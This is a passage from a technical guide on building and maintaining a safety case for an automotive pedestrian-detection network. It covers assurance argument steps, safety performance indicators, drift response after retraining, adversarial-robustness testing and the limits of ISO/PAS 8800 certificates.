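UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, covers more of the car's life. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard's core chapters list what a safety case should address, with prompts graded from mandatory to recommended and a separate category for pitfalls. One clause requires developers to reduce the risks of software updates. Another provision ties field measurements to the exact configuration that produced them, so that developers don't defend a new network with a miss rate measured on an old one. The pedestrian detector assists a driver and so isn't an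 autonomous product, but its team can borrow both ideas.

### Why a good robustness score is weak evidence

Suppose a supplier reports that its detector keeps 85% accuracy under attack. The figure might be correct and still have almost no bearing on whether the car brakes for someone in a patterned jacket. *Assurance 2.0*, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, forces the team to write out the missing steps. Chen and colleagues list its five kinds of step, which for Goal 3 could be as follows:

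1. *Concretion* turns a vague claim into a specific one. "The car withstands adversarial patterns" becomes "the car brakes in time for the wearer of a printed pattern of up to 40 by 50 cm in at least 95% of approaches".
2. *Decomposition* splits the claim into parts, for instance by speed and light.
3. *Substitution* replaces one claim with another that is equivalent or easier to use. Here a claim about dummies on a track stands in for a claim about people on a street.
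4. *Calculation* applies arithmetic. No failures in 59 approaches supports 95% reliability with 95% confidence.
5. *Evidence incorporation* connects the test log to the statement that there were 59 approaches and no failures.

Each step may need a *side claim*, a statement of why the step is valid. For example, substituting a dummy for a person needs the side claim that the network responds to both in the same way. Writing out a side claim often exposes a problem. Two speeds, two kinds of light and two crossing directions make eight situations, so 59 approaches leave only about seven for each, and seven approaches without a failure support a reliability of only 65%. The 95% reliability figure is valid for the average over the tested mix but not for 50 km/h at dusk, where the team probably needs it most.

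A test also has to be one that a vulnerable detector could fail. Assurance 2.0 draws on confirmation theory, which measures evidence by how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a robust detector has a 99% chance of passing a test that uses an old attack developed for another network, and a vulnerable detector has a 90% chance. A pass raises an engineer's confidence that the detector is robust from 50% to only 52%. If the attack is adapted to the car's own network, the chances might be 90% for a robust detector and 5% for a vulnerable one. A pass then raises her confidence from 50% to 95%. An assessor should therefore care more about the attack than about the score.

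Finally, the team has to record its doubts. Assurance 2.0 calls them *defeaters* and includes them in the diagram. The team must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

| Defeater for the track test | What would answer it | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger pattern exists that the testers didn't find | A second team searches independently, with full knowledge of the defences | Open |
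| The radar, not the camera network, triggered the brakes | Logs of which sensor confirmed the dummy | Answered: the camera network did in all 59 approaches |
| Attackers may print the pattern on an umbrella | A new test, or an explicit exclusion | Accepted until the next review |

The aim is a judgment that no credible new information would overturn, which is hard to reach for a claim about future attackers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still has trouble measuring confidence and managing remaining doubts. The list of defeaters is still worth keeping, because an assessor who sees the first one marked "Open" knows to examine it.

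### Indicators that show when a claim has failed

A safety argument for a conventional machine can stay largely unchanged until the next design change, but the detector's argument can become false even if the design stays the same. UL 4600 deals with this by using *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). Each SPI consists of a metric, a threshold and a claim in the safety argument. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds.

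*Lagging* indicators count harm or near misses that have already happened. *Leading* indicators, such as an unexpected rise in the use of fail-safes, are meant to give warning beforehand. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone aren't enough.

Writing a leading indicator for a pedestrian detector is awkward because a car can't count the people it failed to see. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, use this very example. The probability of missing a pedestrian is critical, but nobody can measure it directly while the car is driving. They suggest stand-ins such as the network's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the speed. For a whole fleet there is also the slower option of having people label a random sample. The pedestrian detector could have these two indicators:

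| | Indicator A (leading) | Indicator B (lagging) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal 4, through its limit of 10% missed pedestrians per image | Goal 1 |
| Metric | Pedestrians missed, out of 200 chosen at random and labelled each month in each market | Emergencies in which the car failed to brake for a visible pedestrian, confirmed from recordings |
| Threshold | 25 or more | Two or more in a month |
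| Conditions | Independent scenes within the critical distance; current definition of a pedestrian | Fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day |

Indicator A fires on drift, including concept drift if the annotators apply the new definition. An alarm from the fleet's drift tests can also prompt the team to label extra images before the month ends. Each market needs its own sample. If the northern market supplied only a tenth of a shared sample and its miss rate doubled from 7.5% to 15%, the overall rate would rise to 8.25%, and the indicator would fire in less than 3% of months.

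In a separate northern sample, Indicator A would most likely fire in the first month, while Indicator B would take nearly five years on average. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 15% causes about 6.7 failures in 10,000 emergencies, and this fleet meets only 300 emergencies a month. Indicator B is still necessary because it can catch causes that the labelled sample doesn't contain.

Both indicators are less decisive than the definition suggests. If the true miss rate is 12%, the claim behind Indicator A is false, but the indicator fires in only about 45% of months. If the true rate is 7.5%, the claim is true, but chance will still occasionally produce 25 misses. The team should treat the claim as false once the indicator fires, and reinstate it only after an investigation.

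Ratiu and colleagues, who work mostly at Volkswagen companies, noticed that engineers rarely explain why a set of indicators should keep a safety argument valid. Their pattern presents this explanation as a GSN tree whose three branches require the company to define enough indicators and manage them rigorously, to collect and analyse violations in time, and to respond adequately.

They then question their own tree with eleven *challenge claims*, for instance that the response may come too late to prevent losses. To check whether a challenge is justified, they propose eight *meta-SPIs*, which monitor the indicators. One fires when an indicator high in the tree crosses its threshold but none below it has. If Indicator B fires while Indicator A looks normal, the team is missing a cause, perhaps a patterned jacket or a stuck channel in the processor. Another fires when the same indicator keeps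 firing after the company has responded. They call this initial work and haven't validated the meta-SPIs, but these are easy to add to an existing set of indicators.

### Following an alarm

In November, annotators find that the network missed 31 of 200 pedestrians in the northern market. This triggers Indicator A, and Goal 4 no longer holds there.

The first decision is whether to restrict the operating domain. Ratiu and colleagues list options that include lowering speeds, barring the function from certain areas, and grounding the fleet. One of these would be right for a driverless car, but the earlier objection to switching off emergency braking in snow applies here too. The manufacturer therefore leaves emergency braking on, informs drivers, stops deliveries to new northern regions, and disables any hands-off feature that depends on the same detector.

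The team then looks for the cause. Of the 200 pedestrians, 80 wore hooded coats, and the network missed 24 of them (30%). It missed 7 of the other 120 (6%), close to its usual 5%. The network performs as before on each group, but hooded coats have become far more common. This is an input shift, and the labels follow the current definition, so the team can rule out concept drift.

Next the team collects labelled images of northern pedestrians. It needs enough for training, plus images of another 26,393 independent pedestrians from different streets for the image test. The team must keep the monthly random sample out of the training set. Otherwise Indicator A would start measuring how well the network performs on images it was trained on.

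The retrained network misses 9% of people in hooded coats. When 40% of pedestrians wear such coats, its overall miss rate is 6.6%. This result restores the drift evidence from single images, but retraining changed the weights, so the team has to repeat the emergency test, the fault injection and the attacks on the new network.

### How retraining can make attacks easier

Two invented measurements are enough to show the danger. Let x₁ be how clearly the outline of a head and shoulders stands out, and x₂ how strongly the clothing is textured, both between 0 and 1. The old detector uses only the outline and reports a pedestrian when its score is above zero:

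s_old = x₁ − 0.5

A pedestrian in summer clothes, at (0.9, 0.5), scores 0.4. A person in a quilted hooded coat, at (0.3, 0.9), scores −0.2, so the detector misses her. After retraining on winter images, the detector also uses texture:

s_new = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.6

The new detector is better on ordinary images. The person in the coat now scores 0.5 and the summer pedestrian 0.3, so it finds both. It still ignores an empty bit of street at (0.3, 0.3), which scores −0.7.

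If an attacker can change each measurement by at most ε, hiding the summer pedestrian from the old detector takes a change of 0.4. A change of 0.1 is enough to fool the new detector, because changing both measurements by ε lowers its score by 3ε. Retraining has cut the change an attacker needs to a quarter of its earlier size, because the detector now depends on something that a printed pattern can alter.

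A loss this large is avoidable. A detector with the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 would also classify all three examples correctly, and hiding the summer pedestrian from it would take a change of 0.2. But retraining to reduce misses on ordinary images doesn't favor this version. A network made robust by adversarial training may likewise lose some of that robustness if the team retrains it only on ordinary winter images. The toy example shows that the loss can happen but not how often it happens in real detectors, so the team has to measure it after each retraining.

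The testers must create new patterns for the retrained detector. Old patterns may stop working only because they were made for the old weights, which would make the detector look safer than it is. Suppose a new pattern prevents braking in 5 of 59 approaches. Goal 3 has then failed, and the team has to retrain again with attacked images included.

It should count these attempts. A detector with a true reliability of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of completing 59 approaches without a failure. If the team tests five similar versions, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 22%.

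Once a version passes everything, the team revises the argument by updating the context to name the new software version and northern winters, replacing the old results with the new ones, and recording the hooded coats as a cause with their own test. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer also has to assess whether an update affects a type-approved system, and may need to have the approval extended before sending the update to cars.

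Suppliers make the safety argument harder to keep true. Lee and colleagues warn that a third party may update an AI model without the system owner's control. If a carmaker buys its detector, the contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of any change to the weights or to the software that prepares the images.

### What a certificate shows

Most certificates that companies announce for automotive AI safety cover a company's processes. In April 2025 the Chinese safety firm MUNIK (2025) announced that its development process had received the first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate issued by the testing organisation DEKRA. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) calls Geely the first car manufacturer with a certified AI safety process. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its own first certificate, for the management processes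 of Dongfeng's research centre.

The closest match to the running example is a certificate under ISO 21448. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD audited how Mobileye develops automatic emergency braking, including how it handles the limits of sensors and perception. The certificate is useful evidence that Mobileye looks for functional insufficiencies systematically, but it doesn't give a carmaker a miss rate or the result of a test with a patterned jacket.

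One certificate does cover a product, a circuit design for MACsec, which protects data on a car's internal Ethernet network. Synopsys, the chip-design company, announced the certificate on 5 March, and Embedded Computing Design reported it in May in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026). The company's announcement, *World First* (Suriyanarayanan, 2026), presents the certificate as a shift from how a product was built to how it performs in operation.

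That is a large overstatement for a perception model. The circuit can help stop an attacker from altering pixels between the camera and the processor, and it keeps data timing predictable. But it would also deliver an intact image of a person in a patterned jacket to a network that then fails to detect her. A carmaker could cite the certificate for one narrow claim about digital tampering.

Certifying a trained model would require accepted ways of turning test results into proof of conformity. TÜV SÜD says only a few such procedures exist for AI systems. It said this while announcing a partnership to provide one for machinery, so it had a commercial reason to point out the gap, but the car certificates above are consistent with its claim.

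### Questions for an assessor

- Which safety goal does each result support, and which claim would fall if the result were worse?
- Did the team set the threshold before the test, and what outcome would have counted as a failure?
- Did the people who designed the attacks know about the monitor and every other defence?
- How many versions of the network failed before this one passed?
- Do the FMEDA, the robustness test and the drift test all refer to the weights now in the car?
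- Where does the argument move from single images to whole emergencies, and what evidence supports the assumption that misses are independent?
- Why should anyone believe the simulated results? ISO now has a standard for showing that virtual tests are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, and the team should say whether it used it.
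- Which doubts has the team accepted, who accepted them, and when will somebody look at them again?
- Has any indicator ever fired? If none has, how does the team know that the thresholds are not too loose?
- Who can stop deliveries or disable a feature after an alarm, and how quickly?
- Does each certificate cover a process, a component or this version of the detector?
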